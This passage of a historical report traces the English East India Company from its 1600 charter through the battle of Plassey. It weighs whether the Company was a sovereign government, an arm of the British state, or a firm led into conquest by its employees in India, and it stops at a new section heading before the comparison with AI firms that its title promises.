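# The East India Company: how a private firm combined trade, an army and government, and what that suggests about AI firms

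## The Company from its charter in 1600 to its dissolution in 1874

London merchants founded the English East India Company in 1600 to buy spices in Asia. It later bought cotton cloth and tea there too, and came to rule much of India. By the nineteenth century it collected taxes, ran courts and kept an army that numbered about 260,000 men at its peak, while private investors in Britain traded its stock and drew dividends. The Crown took over its government of India in 1858, but the company formally existed until 1874.

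### The charter and the joint stock

A royal charter made a group of people into one legal body, which could own property and outlive its members. It could also give that body privileges that the Crown denied to everyone else. The merchants who met in London in September 1599 wanted both, because Dutch fleets were already sailing to Java and the English did not want to leave the whole trade to them. Elizabeth I kept the merchants waiting for fifteen months. Ilbert, a former member of the Governor-General's council, explains in his legal history *The Government of India* (1922) that she was negotiating with Spain and did not want to offend its king, who also ruled Portugal and claimed the Asian trade for it.

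The Queen granted the Company its charter on 31 December 1600, and an abstract at British History Online sets out the terms. For fifteen years no English subject outside the Company could trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan without its licence. Anyone who tried would forfeit ship and cargo, half to the Queen and half to the Company. The Company could carry £30,000 of coin or bullion out of England on each voyage, and it paid no customs on the first four. If the trade brought no profit to the realm, the Crown could end the charter on two years' notice.

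Ilbert thinks the conditions of the time justified such a wide monopoly. Beyond Europe, no shared law or diplomacy protected merchants, and competition for trade meant fighting. A lone trader could neither bargain with an Asian ruler nor hold off the Dutch, and no European state had the means to back more than one association strong enough to do so. On this reading, the Company needed some capacity for force from the beginning in order to trade.

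A joint-stock company is a firm owned by investors who hold transferable shares in a common capital. The Company took this form gradually. For about its first twelve years, members subscribed to each voyage separately and divided what that voyage earned. After 1612 they pooled their money for a set term. Jennings (2025), in *Transition to a permanent capital*, describes a series of "terminable stocks", each of which the Company liquidated at the end of its term and replaced with fresh capital. A single lasting stock grew out of the charter that Oliver Cromwell granted in 1657, though Jennings stresses that nobody could be sure that year that the capital would prove permanent. Once it was permanent, investors who wanted to get out had to find a buyer. Permanent capital also suited a firm that had to maintain forts, which were hard to liquidate every few years.

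### A line of dates

Later monarchs added to the powers in the first charter, mostly between 1660 and 1688. From the 1690s Parliament made these decisions, at first selling the Company its privileges and later cutting them back. Most of the dates below come from Ilbert.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1600 | Elizabeth I grants the monopoly, with power to make by-laws and to fine or imprison those who break them |
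| 1609 | James I makes the charter perpetual, but keeps a right to end it on three years' notice if it harms the nation |
| 1615, 1623 | James I lets the Company authorise its commanders to punish serious crimes by its employees, first at sea and then on land, with a jury in capital cases |
| 1661 | Charles II lets it build forts, send out warships and men, make war or peace with non-Christian peoples, and judge everyone living under it by English law |
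| Late 1660s | Charles II hands over the port and island of Bombay for a rent of £10 a year |
| 1677 | The Company gains the right to coin money at Bombay |
| 1683 | It gains express power to raise and train troops and to use martial law |
| 1687 | With James II's approval it sets up a town government at Madras, with a mayor and aldermen, under its own seal |
| 1698 | Parliament authorises a rival company in return for a loan of £2 million |
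| 1709 | The old company surrenders its charters and completes its merger with the rival |
| 1757 | The Company's forces win the battle of Plassey in Bengal |
| 1765 | The Mughal emperor grants it the diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa |
| 1773 | The Regulating Act reorganises its government in Bengal |
| 1784 | Pitt's India Act places a Board of Control, a body of government ministers, over its rule |
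| 1793 | Parliament renews its privileges with little change |
| 1813 | Parliament opens the trade with India to others and leaves it the monopoly of trade with China |
| 1833 | Parliament ends its trading altogether |
| 1853 | Parliament takes away the directors' right to fill posts and opens the civil service to competition |
| 1858 | The Crown takes over the government of India |
| 1874 | The Company dissolves |

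Scholars do not quite agree on when the Company acquired the right to fight. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, writes that it could use the Crown's ships to wage war from 1600 and raise its own forces from 1661. A commentary on the founding text, *Charter of the East India Company*, casts doubt on the earlier date, saying that the 1600 charter put its holders at a disadvantage by omitting the explicit powers of war and diplomacy that the Dutch company had. The wording of 1661 covers sending men and ships to defend the trading posts and choosing officers to command them. Ilbert finds no explicit mention of raising and training an army until 1683. By then the Company already had soldiers, because the Bombay grant had allowed it to take on any of the king's troops there who were willing to serve. Under the 1683 grant, the Crown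 kept the "sovereign right" over all the Company's forts and could intervene in any question of war or peace when it pleased.

The merger of 1709 ended a fight over who could grant a monopoly. Merchants outside the Company had attacked its privileges for years, and in January 1694 the House of Commons resolved that every English subject had an equal right to trade with the East Indies unless an Act of Parliament forbade it. Parliament then used the authority it had claimed to raise money. In 1698 it gave subscribers to a £2 million loan the right to trade. Most of them formed the new company, and the old company quietly bought £315,000 of the loan. The newcomers had the better legal title, but the old firm had the ships, the stations and the experience. The two companies began trading jointly in 1702. Each later extension of the monopoly also required a loan to the government. The Company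 lent £200,000 free of interest in 1730 and accepted a lower rate on the existing debt, then lent more than £1 million at 3 per cent in 1744.

### Trading by permission

The Company's English charter bound only English subjects. It gave the Company no rights against anyone else in India, where it did most of its business after the Dutch drove it from the spice islands of present-day Indonesia in the 1620s. Much of India belonged to the Mughal empire, one of the richest states in the world, whose emperors governed through provincial officials. The Company needed the emperor's permission to trade there. James I sent Sir Thomas Roe as ambassador in 1615 to request it, and the emperor Jahangir told his governors to let English merchants live and trade wherever they chose.

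The merchants worked from "factories", which were warehouses with living quarters. By 1647 the Company had 23 factories and settlements in India and only 90 employees. It operated there with the Mughals' permission and challenged them only once that century, when it went to war with them in 1686. It lost, and in 1690 it sent envoys to prostrate themselves before the emperor Aurangzeb and promise an indemnity.

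After Aurangzeb died in 1707, rebellions and wars of succession weakened the central government. The nawabs, provincial rulers who in theory served the emperor, became independent in practice, but they and the Company both continued to act in his name. The Company obtained a trading licence from the emperor Farrukhsiyar in 1717 and concentrated on Bengal, which according to Srivastava supplied 70 per cent of its trade about a decade later. The diwani of 1765 was also formally an appointment by the emperor. Ilbert therefore traces British authority in India both to the Crown and Parliament and to the Mughal emperor and other Indian rulers.

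### Shareholders, directors and councils

The Company belonged to its proprietors, the holders of its stock. Bowen (1991), in *The 'Little Parliament'*, counts 2,826 stock accounts in March 1773. Bankers, shipowners and City merchants held much of the stock, along with men who had made money in India and come home. The British called these men "nabobs", a corruption of nawab. They bought in for the dividend or for influence over appointments, according to *Government of the East India Company* (2021). Bowen (2009), in *People*, finds that speculation and infighting during the 1760s changed the make-up of the investors very quickly.

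For much of the eighteenth century, a shareholder with £500 or more of stock had one vote in the General Court, or Court of Proprietors. Rich investors got round this by "splitting" their stock into £500 parcels and lending them to friends before an election. An hour's ownership was enough to vote until 1767, when Parliament required six months. From 1773, shareholders had one vote for £1,000 of stock, two for £3,000, three for £6,000 and a maximum of four for holdings above £10,000. The Company's rules were meant to prevent an investor from buying control by buying enough stock, as is possible in a modern company with one vote per share. Control went to whoever could organise a few hundred voters, which is partly why the Company's meetings resembled parliamentary politics. One visitor in 1767 called the Court "the most riotous assembly I ever saw", though Bowen also found observers who admired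 the speeches.

The proprietors met every quarter and elected the 24 directors, each of whom had to own £2,000 of stock. Until 1784 the proprietors could also overturn the directors' decisions. The Court of Directors ran the business, meeting about three times a week and working through ten sub-committees. One of these was for private trade, which employees carried on for their own profit, and another was for preventing it.

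In India the Company had three main centres of government, the presidencies of Bengal, Madras and Bombay. A governor or president headed each one and made decisions by majority vote with a council of senior employees, usually twelve to sixteen. The councils answered to the directors in London and, before 1773, were independent of one another. In Bengal the arrangement worked so badly that Robert Clive, the commander at Plassey and later governor, handed the council's work to a smaller committee.

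A ship took about five months to reach India, so a council that asked London for instructions could expect to wait about ten months for an answer, long enough for a war to start and finish. The directors could not manage events as they happened, so they relied on setting general policy, choosing the men who would apply it, and punishing them afterwards, as they did in 1732 when they dismissed the whole Bengal council. This is why they defended their control of appointments so stubbornly when Parliament began to interfere with it.

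### Four sources of power

In *The Sources of Social Power* (first volume 1986), the sociologist Michael Mann divides power into four kinds. Ideological power comes from controlling beliefs and values, economic power from controlling production and exchange, military power from organised force, and political power from making and enforcing rules over a territory. Different organisations, such as a church, a bank, an army and a state, can hold them. In this report, "fusion of power" means that one organisation holds several kinds and can use each to support the others.

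Around 1700 the Company had economic power through its trade, but military and political power only within a few coastal settlements such as Madras and Bombay. In 1765 it held all three across Bengal, although a puppet nawab kept the criminal courts and Indian officials still collected the taxes. In 1833 it lost its trade but continued to govern, with an army and tax revenue, under the supervision of the Board of Control.

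Ideological power is harder to find at any of these dates. The Madras charter of 1687 provided for a school to teach Indian children English and accounts, and the charter of 1698 required the Company's chaplains to learn local languages so that they could teach Protestantism to its Indian servants. These efforts were small, and in Bengal the Company relied on the emperor's prestige instead. According to Ilbert, Clive wanted the substance of territorial power without the name, and a Mughal grant served that purpose well.

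### Three views of the Company

Historians disagree about what kind of body the Company was. Some call it a company-state, a chartered company that was also a government with its own political aims. Srivastava limits this view to part of the Company's history. From the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, she argues that the Company first treated its authority as a privilege lent by Crown and Parliament, then claimed it as its own right after the conquest of Bengal.

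On a second view, the Company was an arm of the British state. Its powers came from charters and statutes, and the state could enlarge or revoke them. The politician Edmund Burke argued a version of this before the House of Lords in 1788, when he opened the prosecution of Warren Hastings, the former governor-general. He said the Company had come to resemble "a delegation to the whole power and sovereignty of this kingdom" and was answerable as such.

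According to the third view, the distance between London and Bengal allowed the trading firm's men there to lead it into conquest. The owners wanted dividends and the directors wanted cargoes, but those men had armies available and could make their own fortunes.

Each view implies different evidence. If the Company was a government in its own right, its directors should have been planning for territory and revenue well before Plassey. If it was an arm of the state, ministers should have been able to make it obey when they tried. If the third view is right, there should be records of London forbidding wars and employees fighting them anyway.

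## Whether the Company was a government in its own right or an arm of the British state

In *The Company-State* (2011), the historian Philip Stern concluded from the Company's records from before Plassey that it was already a government. Earlier writers had mostly dated British rule in India from 1757 and treated the Company until then as a trading firm, which made its later role as a ruler look like an anomaly. Adam Smith called it a "strange absurdity". In 1833 the politician Thomas Macaulay thought it "strange, very strange" that a society of traders ruled more people, and commanded a larger army, than the British government did directly.

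Stern thinks this seemed strange only to people who expected companies to trade and states to govern. In seventeenth-century England, towns, guilds and universities were also corporations with authority over their members. The historian Douglas Peers (2012), reviewing the book, highlights Stern's comparison of the Company's governors to manorial lords, who held courts and levied fines on their own estates. Stern also rejects words such as "semi-sovereign" for the early Company because they compare it with a national state that was still taking shape (quoted in *The company-state and sovereignty*, on the research blog Whites Writing Whiteness).

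### Government before Plassey

Charles II's grant of Bombay was the first Company charter to mention sovereignty. According to Srivastava, the directors thought in 1674 that they could settle Bombay "in the way of a colony", and a decade later they called it the principal seat of their power as well as of their trade. McCord, in a dissertation on the town, finds that the Company invested heavily in infrastructure there and built a new administration. Elsewhere in South Asia, it tended to take over local ways of producing wealth and governing.

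At Madras the Company's officials decided who could carry an umbrella, which was a matter of rank. They modelled the town's corporation on Plymouth's, and the Madras mayor and twelve aldermen soon resented the governor's authority over them. The Company minted coins with designs borrowed from several authorities. It executed people on the island of St Helena and set up admiralty courts that could seize the property of British subjects. Peers notes that critics in England cited the executions and the courts as evidence that the Company was undermining Parliament. *The Company-State* adds that the Company also collected taxes and managed public health.

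Governing cost money, and by the 1680s the directors wanted the Company's government to pay for itself. In 1682 they described revenue as "essential to all Governments in ye World". In 1689 they told their council at Bombay that it must care about increasing revenue as much as about trade, because revenue "must make us a nation in India". Without it, they wrote, they were only a large number of interlopers with a royal charter, fit to trade wherever nobody powerful cared to stop them. Interlopers were English merchants who traded in Asia without the Company's licence, and the Company prosecuted them.

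This letter is the best single piece of evidence for Stern's view. It shows that the directors thought a royal charter united them in law but could not make an Indian ruler respect them. They expected to get that respect from taxes and the soldiers that taxes would pay for. Two years later they held up the Dutch company as a model because it used local revenue to support what they called its "soveraigne state in India". Still, the directors were describing something they wanted, and the fact that they had to tell their officials to start thinking like a government suggests that the Company may not have been much of one yet.

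### The case against Thomas Sandys

Interlopers threatened both the Company's profits and its claim to decide which English people could be in Asia. In 1682 it sued one of them, Thomas Sandys. The Admiralty stopped his ship on the Thames for the Company. Sandys did not deny that he was heading east. He argued that the Admiralty had jurisdiction only over the high seas, and that the common law let him sail where he liked because a charter granting a monopoly was void.

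At the trial, in 1683 and 1684, the Company said that it, not the Crown, maintained the forts and soldiers in Asia and conducted the diplomacy without which no English ship could trade there. Sandys's lawyers agreed, but argued that powers on that scale altered the constitution of England and made the Company "a sort of republic for the management of trade". Both sides therefore told the court that the Company governed, but they disagreed about whether English law allowed it to.

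The court found for the Company and upheld its patent, as Jeffreys set out in *The Argument of the Lord Chief Justice*. The ruling rested on the king's authority, since he alone had power over this trade, as he had over war and peace. On that reasoning, the Company was using a power that belonged to the king. But the decision ended with an idea from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius that favoured the Company. The Company had held the trade for nearly a hundred years, and such possession "will in time give a right".

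Historians disagree about how long the ruling stood. Some think the same court reversed it in *Nightingale v. Bridges*, a case about the Royal African Company's monopoly of trade with West Africa. *Parting Companies* challenges the broader belief behind this view, that the judges consistently supported Parliament against royal monopolies. The directors had already gone further than the court by claiming, about two years after the judgment, that the sovereignty of Crown and Parliament extended no farther than England, Wales and the town of Berwick-upon-Tweed.

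### The war of 1686 to 1690

The Company also tried to act on these ideas. In the late 1680s it sent a powerful force of troops and ships to Bengal. History Today's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company* points out that Clive was therefore the second Englishman to lead such a force there. Sir Josiah Child, the City financier who led the Company at the time, had adopted armed force as a deliberate policy. *John Company Armed* (Vaughn, 2018) treats the attacks on the Mughals as the climax of an aggressive programme of expansion that began in the 1670s. The Company was also fighting Siam in the same years and had recently put down a rebellion at Bombay.

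The attempt was far beyond the Company's strength. The Mughal emperor ruled about 100 million people and commanded hundreds of thousands of cavalry, according to the political scientists Phillips and Sharman (2020) in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*. According to the London Review of Books' review of their book *Outsourcing Empire*, the Company rarely had more than a thousand troops in India before 1750. The war is therefore good evidence that London wanted power in India seventy years before Plassey but could not get it while the Mughal empire was strong.

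The envoys who prostrated themselves before the Mughal emperor in 1690 represented the Company, so their surrender did not humiliate the English king. Phillips and Sharman count this among the advantages of chartered companies, which could submit to rulers in one place and govern in another without harming a European monarch's dignity. The directors also saw an advantage in keeping the Company separate from the nation. They told their employees to obtain Mughal grants in the name of the Company only, "& not the English Nacon in general", so that nobody could later say the grants belonged to England.

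After 1690 the Company went back to petitioning, but it asked for more than trade. John Surman, an employee at Patna, set out for the Mughal court in 1715 with 1,200 porters and 160 wagons of presents and supplies. According to Stern, he requested free passage for goods, permanent rights as zamindar, or revenue-collecting landholder, over Calcutta and the towns around it, and immunity from the demands of local officials. He also asked for the right to coin money at Madras and Bombay, and for standing power to punish Mughal subjects who committed crimes within the Company's jurisdiction in Bengal. Company officials in Bombay insisted that any grant should bar Britons without a Company licence from living in the Mughal empire.

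The embassy considered flattering the emperor Farrukhsiyar by renaming Calcutta Farrukhbandar, but dropped the idea because a port with his name might give him grounds to post officials there or tax it. For a year and a half the embassy made no progress, while spending more each month than Calcutta's garrison cost. It received its grant in 1717, supposedly because its surgeon had cured the emperor of an illness.

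The embassy partly supports Stern's argument. The Company was still seeking courts, coinage and revenue a generation after its defeat, so the plans of the 1680s were not a passing idea of Child's. But it wanted these things only for a few ports and the villages near them. Nothing in Surman's list looks like preparation for taxing all of Bengal, which according to Srivastava had twice as many people as England.

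### The case for an arm of the state

Someone who thinks the Company was an arm of the British state can accept all of this, because a colonial governor also hangs people, collects taxes and holds parades without being a sovereign. On this view, sovereignty depends on where authority comes from and who can take it away. The Company's authority came from royal charters, which the Crown had reserved a right to end, and in 1698 Parliament set up a competitor by statute. Stern replies that neither the Crown nor Parliament could simply revoke the charters, and that the charters did not oblige the Company to serve either. That is true of the wording, since the Crown could end the charters only under certain conditions. But the Company had to merge with the competitor Parliament had created, so it did not have final control over its own existence.

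The state's military help is a stronger argument. The Company was mainly a maritime power, and after 1688 pirates, interlopers and European competitors quickly exhausted its resources at sea. It turned to the Admiralty to protect the routes to its trading posts, and Peers reports that it gave up some of its autonomy in return. In the 1750s the British army and navy joined the Company's forces in the campaigns that gave it power in Bengal. Crown troops also fought beside the Company's against the French in the Third Carnatic War of 1756 to 1763, the last of three wars in which the two nations' companies competed for influence in southern India. When the spoils had to be divided, the government's law officers implied that the king and the Company had been fighting separate wars at the same time. They needed some such distinction to work out who owned what, but it also shows how hard it had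 become to tell whether the Crown or the Company had made the conquests.

Phillips and Sharman explain this arrangement by the weakness of European rulers around 1600, who wanted trade and influence overseas but could barely govern their own countries. England had no permanent public debt until 1694, so its kings could not easily borrow for projects that took decades to pay off. Merchants had the money but would not risk it without some prospect of a large return. A monopoly gave them that prospect and cost the ruler almost nothing. Spain had done something similar in the Americas, where adventurers who armed and financed themselves did most of the conquering and the Crown tried to control them afterwards.

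Companies were also good at the work. A company with its own guns could protect itself more cheaply and reliably than unarmed merchants could, and could also attack competitors. Its pooled capital let it survive a bad voyage or a fall in the price of pepper. The English Company managed employees it could not watch by letting them trade on their own account and buy its shares, which gave them some reason to want it to prosper.

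In Portugal, the king ran such an enterprise himself. His officials in Asia served for three years and had no stake in the revenue, so they diverted as much of it as they could. The king still had to pay for defence, and his underfunded forces lost strongholds to the Dutch company. The French tried a company, but royal officials controlled it and broke their promises to investors. Its shares were so unattractive that nobles could settle a fine by agreeing to buy some.

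The comparison with the French company weakens the simplest version of the view that the English Company was an arm of the state. The French company clearly was one, with ministers in charge of it, and it did badly. The English state gained power in Asia cheaply because it left the merchants alone, but after a century of this the Company may have stopped being its instrument. Phillips and Sharman conclude that such companies were not "mere proxies" for their home states. However, a review of their book in Connections warns against dismissing the French case too quickly. French competitors were the first to take territory and build up armies in India, and their company's subordination to the state looks more like the arrangements that came later.

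On Phillips and Sharman's account, the bargain depended on the home state remaining weak and the company keeping its military costs low enough to pay its investors. Neither condition held by the late eighteenth century. Britain could by then send its own forces across the world, and the Company's wars had become so expensive that it needed money from Parliament, which wanted to supervise the Company in exchange.

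### Layered sovereignty

Many people in the seventeenth century did not share the assumption made so far that a power to govern has one owner. Historians call it layered sovereignty when several bodies share authority over the same place without a clear ranking. Ship captains, towns, trading companies and colonial governors all exercised some of what would now count as state power, and often nobody had settled what should happen if they disagreed.

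Political theorists disliked the idea of divided sovereignty. Jean Bodin argued in 1576 that the marks of sovereignty could belong only to a sovereign prince, because a power he shared with his subjects would no longer distinguish him from them. Thomas Hobbes also held that sovereignty was indivisible. Srivastava points out that both men were proposing a remedy for the disorder around them, and that their theories are a poor guide to how Europe actually worked. Grotius, who also worked as a lawyer for the Dutch company, called sovereignty indivisible but accepted that a people choosing a king might keep some powers for itself.

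Authority in Madras around 1690 was layered. The mayor and aldermen answered to a Company governor, who answered to directors in London, and the king had kept a final right over the Company's forts. The Company also relied on grants from Indian rulers, and was still copying out those from the 1640s when it prepared Surman's embassy in 1715. Authority was layered among Indian rulers too, even at the highest ranks. The nizam of Hyderabad, a great prince of southern India, ranked second in the Mughal hierarchy but in many ways behaved as an independent sovereign.

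In this period, the Company can be seen as both a government in its own right and an arm of the British state. Its directors wrote in 1669 that they acted by the king's authority and their subordinates acted by theirs. The Company held its powers by grant and used them to govern for its own purposes. By 1788, Burke was calling it "a subordinate sovereign power", a phrase Bodin would have found contradictory.

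Layered sovereignty is a weak explanation because almost any evidence fits it. A historian can cite one layer when the Company defers to the king and another when it ignores him. Conflicts are more informative because one side has to give way. The Company won against Sandys with the help of the king's Admiralty and judges, lost to the emperor, and had to accept a merger in its conflict with Parliament in the 1690s. In the seventeenth century, the Company governed its settlements largely as it pleased, but it did not win a serious contest with a stronger power by itself. The ambiguity lasted partly because little was at stake in a few distant ports, so ministers had little reason to work out who was sovereign over them.

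### Srivastava's study of the minutes

The question mattered more once the Company held Bengal. In 1769 Clive told the House of Commons that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country" larger than France and Spain together. By his figures it had twenty million subjects, an income of five to six million a year and an army of fifty thousand men. He had earlier been more discreet, advising the directors to take Bengal's revenue behind a puppet nawab so as not to offend other Europeans, who might refuse to recognise the Company as ruler. Srivastava stresses that Clive's speech did not trace this sovereignty to any grant from Crown or Parliament. But that omission is weak evidence that the Company was sovereign in its own right. Clive was telling the House how much the Company held, and a listener could easily have concluded that something so large ought to belong to the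 nation.

Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* is the most systematic attempt to find out whether the Company's leaders thought of their authority as borrowed. It draws on 16,740 sets of minutes. She photographed 14,400 of them, covering the years up to 1780, at the British Library and took the rest from a commercial digital archive. Software could not read the handwriting, so she read the pages herself and copied out the relevant parts by hand.

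Srivastava explains in her online appendix how she traced discussions of sovereignty in the Company's records, although the word was not yet in regular use. She began with the 812 special meetings of shareholders held up to 1780. These had to approve every new charter, so any bargaining over the Company's powers ought to appear in them. She excluded the 212 meetings held for elections and read the records of the other 600 in full. The directors, she noticed, tended to speak of "rights" when they made claims about their jurisdiction and status, so she then skimmed the much larger set of directors' minutes for mentions of rights and votes about them, often using the Company's own indexes. She counted one discussion each time the subject appeared as an item of business. In letters from India she looked for "authority", the word the Company's officials there preferred.

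Her published count covers 1750 to 1775. It rises in 1753, 1761 and 1764–65, when the Company was making agreements with the French, the Dutch and the Levant Company, an English firm that traded with the Ottoman Empire. It rises again between 1765 and 1767, after the grant of the diwani, and peaks in 1773, when Parliament was debating the Regulating Act.

Srivastava finds that the Company shifted from borrowed authority to a right of its own, and explains this by arguing that "war awakens sovereigns". A body that negotiates a peace has to state what it is entitled to, and after enough negotiations it may come to believe its own claims. During the war of 1749 to 1754, for example, the English and French companies secretly discussed a treaty that would divide territory, recognise other rulers and exchange prisoners and deserters.

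Srivastava's main evidence for the change is the directors' petitions of 1773. The Company had run out of money, and the prime minister, Lord North, offered a loan of about £1.5 million on condition that it accept a new governor-general and closer supervision. When the directors petitioned against the rival company in 1698, they had defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". In 1773 they dropped the words "privileges" and "inheritances", accused Parliament of infringing "sacred rights", and called the choice of their own officials in India an "undoubted legal right". In Srivastava's reading, the Company had gained a right through long possession, as the judges in Sandys's case had predicted.

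Because the minutes come from London, they show that the directors themselves made these claims, and historians can no longer attribute them to ambitious men in Bengal. The subject usually came up in the minutes when another power was disputing what the Company held.

It is harder to tell whether the directors' beliefs changed. The published count covers only 25 years, so it cannot show a rise across the whole period from 1678, and Srivastava gives no matching count of appeals to privilege. The highest count, in 1773, comes from a quarrel with Parliament over money and appointments, which fits her theory about war less well than the earlier peaks do. The minutes for that year also fill several volumes, compared with one large volume for most years, and a count of discussions tends to rise with the total amount of discussion.

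The word "rights" is also hard to interpret, because an English borough or landowner would have used it to defend a charter or an estate without claiming to be a state. In the same petitions the directors appealed to "the Law of the Land" and "the public faith of the Nation", and a body that considers itself sovereign does not usually ask another country's law to protect it. Srivastava accepts that the claim still rested on the charter, but argues that the charter's force no longer came only from Crown and Parliament. The change in vocabulary did not last, however. When another bill threatened the Company in 1783, the directors complained it would strip them of their "rights and privileges".

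The minutes also have gaps. They record decisions and letters but not debates, so a director who thought the whole claim absurd could leave little trace. Srivastava suggests that during the Hastings trial the directors may have kept their strategy out of the minutes because their opponents could read them. Some of her best quotations also come from long before the Company ruled Bengal. Directors said that English sovereignty ended at Berwick in the 1680s, decades before Plassey. The record fits Stern's account at least as well, in which an old ambition became a serious matter once the Company had a province and an army.

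### Who owned Bengal

After 1765 the two views gave different answers to the practical question of who owned the revenue of Bengal. The charters could not settle it, because no English king had owned Bengal or granted it to anyone. The Company had won Bengal in war and then received the diwani from the Mughal emperor. In 1767 the directors separated the profits of trade from the revenue of Bengal, and claimed that the public had no right to a share of the latter.

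If the Company was a government in its own right, it could reasonably claim Bengal, because it had a valid grant from the country's ruler and the British Crown was a third party. Hastings later reasoned the same way when he said his rights over Benares, a territory next to Bengal, came from Mughal custom and not from any Act of Parliament. If the Company was an arm of the state, its employees had conquered Bengal as the king's subjects, with help from the king's forces, and could not keep it for themselves. Lord Chatham, who as William Pitt had directed the war against France, said the legal right lay with the Crown. In 1773 the House of Commons voted by a wide margin that all territory acquired by subjects belonged to the Crown.

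Ministers were less consistent in practice. On paper, the Crown had kept the right to intervene in any question of war or peace since 1683. Yet in 1769, when a royal ship was going to India under an arrangement with the Company, the Crown asked for its commander to have a vote in the Company's governing councils. The directors' minutes describe this as a question of what powers it was proper "for the company to give the crown". The directors refused him a general vote on war and peace and let him take part only when the king's own forces were involved.

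Layered sovereignty had allowed such arrangements, but critics were increasingly unwilling to accept it. William Bolts, an opponent of the Company, wrote in 1772 that it was ridiculous to put "mere traders" between the real sovereign in Britain and two "mock Sovereigns" in India. The next year Parliament resolved that the Company's civil and military powers "of right belong to the State". The directors answered that they would rather go without the government loan than accept its terms. They objected most to losing control over appointments, and warned that the bill would transfer the Company's powers to the Crown "under the colour of regulation".

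North got much of the supervision he wanted but decided not to press the question of who owned Bengal. He also left the Company's monopoly alone, because it was the main way money from India reached Britain.

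## The view that its employees in India turned a trading firm into a ruler

In 1773 Parliament and the directors argued about who owned Bengal, a province that nobody in London had decided to take. In the 1740s and 1750s the directors had constantly warned their employees to stay out of Indian politics and acquire no territory. Marshall (1996), in *The Origins of British Empire in India*, concludes that the conquests were "neither planned nor directed from Britain". The Company's employees in Calcutta and Madras made them, mostly by seizing chances for limited gains. London never gave back any of the territory, despite its official policy against conquest.

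Political scientists would call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone gives a task to an agent who has different goals and knows more about the situation. *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of the great powers since 1816, finds that people on the frontier began nearly one in four of these powers' territorial gains without authority from the capital. This happened more often in places that the telegraph had not reached. The study covers states in a later period, but the Company had a worse version of the same problem in the 1750s. Its directors waited about ten months for an answer to a letter, and their employees in India had businesses of their own.

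### Low salaries and private trade

The directors paid employees in India "meagre salaries" but expected dedication to the Company's interests (Parker, 1977, *The Directors of the East India Company, 1754-1790*). Most employees saw the posting as a necessary evil. They hoped to make a fortune quickly and get home before the climate killed them. In 1754 the directors told them to avoid "an expensive manner of living" and to go to church every Sunday.

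The fortunes came from private trade, which the directors allowed within Asia as long as employees left the trade with Europe to the Company. Marshall finds that private trade was the growing part of British business in India. The Company's own exports had stayed at about the same level since the 1720s, while private traders took over much of India's most profitable shipping and, in Bengal, moved into inland trade. They arrived with little capital and borrowed from Indians. Robins (2012) writes in *The Corporation That Changed the World* that almost all the English in Calcutta owed money to Indian lenders in the years before Plassey.

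Private trade also brought the Company into conflict with the nawabs of Bengal. The Mughal grant of 1717 let the Company's president at Calcutta issue passes, called dastaks, that exempted goods from duty. The grant did not list the goods, but most people understood it to cover only exports. The president gave passes to employees for their private trade and sold others to Asian merchants. Each misused pass cost the nawab revenue and let its holder undersell merchants who paid the duty. In 1727 the nawab's officials stopped a Company fleet coming down from Patna and found it loaded with salt, which was part of the internal trade. The nawabs made the Company pay extra duties seven times between 1727 and 1749. By 1756 they estimated their loss since 1717 at 15 million rupees.

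By then the English were losing inland trade to French competitors, and the Company's exports from Bengal were falling. In 1752 Robert Orme, a leading Company merchant in Calcutta, wrote to his friend Robert Clive in Madras that it would be "a good deed to swing the old Dog", meaning the nawab, and added that he was not speaking at random. The letter shows that at least one senior employee was thinking about removing the nawab four years before the crisis, though it is not evidence of a plan.

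Employees also needed soldiers, and they got them through the wars with France. Before the 1740s the Company kept a few hundred soldiers at each of its main settlements. In 1747 it asked the government for warships to protect its trade from the French. Ministers sent ships and royal troops, and told the commanders to follow the Company's instructions as its employees in India interpreted them. The directors said all these forces were only for defence. But from 1749 the French lent troops to claimants to Indian thrones in return for grants of revenue, and the English at Madras copied them.

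Welsch (2010), in *Forging the Conqueror's Sword*, complains that historians who credit the Company's men in India with its conquests seldom ask why those men came to want an empire, or why the conquests began in Bengal when they did. Shrinking profits in Bengal and the example of southern India partly answer these questions. By 1756, Company officers at Madras had spent several years learning that an Indian prince would pay well for a small, drilled army.

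### The fall of Calcutta and the battle of Plassey

In 1756 the Company's officials in Calcutta strengthened Fort William without the Mughal emperor's permission, because they expected a French attack. The new nawab, Siraj-ud-daula, ordered them to stop, and when they ignored him he besieged the fort and took the town in June. The directors in London had no part in the decision to defy him. The voyage took five months, so they could not have heard of the loss before about November, and their orders could not have reached Bengal before the following spring.

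Without waiting for instructions from London, the Company's council at Madras sent Clive north with an expedition, and he recaptured Calcutta in January 1757. Until then the employees could claim to be following orders, since they were defending a settlement. Clive then joined a conspiracy to replace the nawab.

LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2020) names the Jagat Seths as the instigators. They were a family of Marwari bankers from western India who managed the finances of Bengal's nawabs and strongly influenced who became nawab. The conspirators chose Mir Jafar, the commander of Siraj-ud-daula's own army, to replace him. Nabakrishna Deb, a Calcutta merchant who had smuggled food into the besieged town, was Clive's go-between in the negotiations. The Company's men in effect hired out their troops to the conspirators, as they had done for princes in the south.

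The armies met at Plassey on 23 June. Clive had about 900 Europeans and 2,000 sepoys, the Indian soldiers of the Company's army, and with Mir Jafar on his side he won easily. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) repeats one Indian historian's description of Plassey as "a transaction, not a battle". Mir Jafar was buying a throne, and most of the money went to the British side, though the Royal Collection Trust describes the arrangement as Clive bribing Mir Jafar. The victors shared out the Bengal treasury. According to Marshall, the army and the navy each received about £275,000 to distribute, and Clive and other commanders also took huge personal gifts. The navy belonged to the king, so the profits did not go only to Company men.

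The directors could not have known of the battle until about the end of November. By then Mir Jafar had been on the throne for five months and his English allies had been paid. To undo the coup, the directors would have had to order their employees to fight the ruler those employees had just installed.

Some historians, including Sushil Chaudhury, give the Indian conspirators a smaller role. They argue that the British provoked the crisis of 1756 and 1757 for their own purposes and then took Bengal by force. This account makes the employees look much more like aggressors than Marshall's does, but both place the decision in Bengal.

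### Why bankers and merchants sided with the Company

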